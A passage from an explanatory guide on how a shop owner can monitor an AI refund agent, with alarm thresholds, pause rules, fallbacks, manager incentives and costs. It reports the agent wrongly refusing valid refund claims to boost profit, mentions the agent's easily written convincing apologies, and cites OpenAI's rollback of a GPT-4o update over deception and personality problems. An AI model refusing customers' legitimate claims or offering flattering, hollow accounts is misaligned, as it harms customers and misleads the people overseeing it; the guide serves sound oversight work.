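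The owner should also talk to customers, perhaps twenty a month. Half of the calls should go to people who asked for a refund, including those who gave up halfway, because few other customers have dealt with the agent. It helps to ask about events, such as whether the money arrived, whether the agent said anything that turned out to be false, and whether the customer had to ask twice. The owner should note who didn't answer, since angry customers may be the least willing to talk. The owner can then use a long-running holdout group to check whether the agent's customers really buy less than others.

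### Alarms, pauses and repairs

Monitoring trust, reputation and option value protects them only if somebody acts on the readings, and people find reasons to wait when profits are good. The owner should therefore decide beforehand which of the agent's activities to stop at which readings.

| Reading | Alarm | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Valid claims refused, in a sample of 50 | 3 or more | The agent only drafts decisions, and an employee makes them |
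| A supplier asks for a new check or deposit | Once | The agent stops negotiating with that supplier until the owner has called |
| Satisfaction rises while fewer customers return | Two quarters running | The owner takes satisfaction out of the agent's score |
| An employee reports in writing that a new version seems wrong | Once | The old version stays until somebody has looked into it |

The first threshold is a compromise between false alarms and missed problems. An agent that wrongly refuses 2% of valid claims through honest mistakes will set off the alarm in about 8% of quarters, and one that wrongly refuses 12% will set it off in 95% of them. The shop pays every wrongly refused claim it finds, whether or not the alarm goes off.

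The last row follows a rule that OpenAI adopted after the GPT-4o update. The company committed to blocking a release if testers' impressions point to problems with, for example, deception or personality, even when A/B tests look good. OpenAI made that promise within a week of an embarrassing failure, and it will be harder to keep when a popular release is late. The shop can limit the delay by giving whoever investigates a one-week deadline.

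Pausing the agent also requires a fallback. OpenAI could restore the earlier GPT-4o within a day. Klarna had a harder time going back, in Leggett's view, because it had laid off service staff who knew how the company worked. The shop should keep the previous version of its agent available and keep at least one employee who can run the refund desk.

The agent should not go back to spending an asset as soon as the alarm stops. In the invented shop, goodwill that has fallen to 0.97 takes eleven quarters to recover to 0.99 on its own. The owner can shorten this by finding the customers whose claims the agent wrongly refused, paying them and apologising. Repaying the $8,000 makes financial sense if it restores about a third of the lost goodwill, and the shop owes the money anyway.

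A workable rule is that the agent may again offer fewer vouchers or slower replies only after the shop has paid the customers the agent refused, somebody has found out why it refused them, and two samples in a row have come in below the alarm level. An apology from the agent doesn't count, because it can easily write a convincing one.

### The manager who would rather not know

Suppose the agent's manager earns a bonus of 10% of profit above $100,000 a quarter. The refusals add $800 to the bonus, and measuring goodwill can only cause the manager trouble. The manager can weaken the measurement without hiding any results, by postponing the survey, cutting the sample, or letting complaints go where few people will see them.

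Klarna's marketing chief, David Sandström, set up an AI version of himself in 2026 so that employees angry about budget cuts could phone it and vent. "I just didn't want to hear the whining in the meetings anymore," he said, according to Entrepreneur's *Have a Complaint?* The AI apologised readily and accepted the blame. Sandström wanted meetings to focus on the future, which is reasonable, and some people may say more to a machine than to their boss. But a company learns from a line like this only if somebody with the power to change things reads what callers say.

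The owner can give the manager a financial reason to monitor goodwill by counting changes in it toward the bonus. The manager would then lose $1,700 for the quarter of refusals instead of gaining $800. The manager may try to avoid the reading, so a missing one should count as a fall to the floor of 0.95, which would cost the manager $3,400. That gives the manager a reason to make sure the bookkeeper gets the sample on time. The ledger should go straight to the owner, not through the manager.

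This doesn't help when the owner is the one who benefits. An owner about to sell the shop gains from a year of high profits and an empty second page. Leggett wondered whether Klarna's reported savings were partly due to its stock-market listing in September 2025, though she offered no evidence. Buyers can protect themselves by asking for the ledger and treating its absence as a bad sign.

### What the routine costs

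For the shop, rechecking 50 refund requests at five minutes each takes about four hours a quarter. Sixty calls to customers take ten hours, and reviewing the ledger and supplier emails takes perhaps eight more. At $40 an hour, the routine costs roughly $900, or just under 1% of quarterly profit. Three months of refused refunds leave the owner $17,000 worse off, so the routine pays for itself if it prevents one such quarter every four or five years. False alarms add a little to the cost because an employee spends two or three hours a week on refunds while the agent is paused.

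Larger companies report spending far more time on safeguards. In Sinch's survey, 84% of AI engineering teams spent at least half their time on safety infrastructure, but that figure includes data protection and other work, and Sinch has a commercial interest in selling them a way to reduce it. An owner with little time should drop the surveys first and keep the sample of refund decisions, because the sample is cheap, quick and hard for the agent to influence.

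Reviews also become less careful over time. In Semafor's *Klarna on the fight for ‘top of wallet’* (2026), Siemiatkowski said that the rules requiring banks to assess the risks of each new product are mostly sensible, but that many organisations apply them poorly and turn them into bureaucracy. The shop's owner can check for this by slipping three wrongly refused claims into the bookkeeper's next sample. If the report mentions none of them, nobody is reading the requests.
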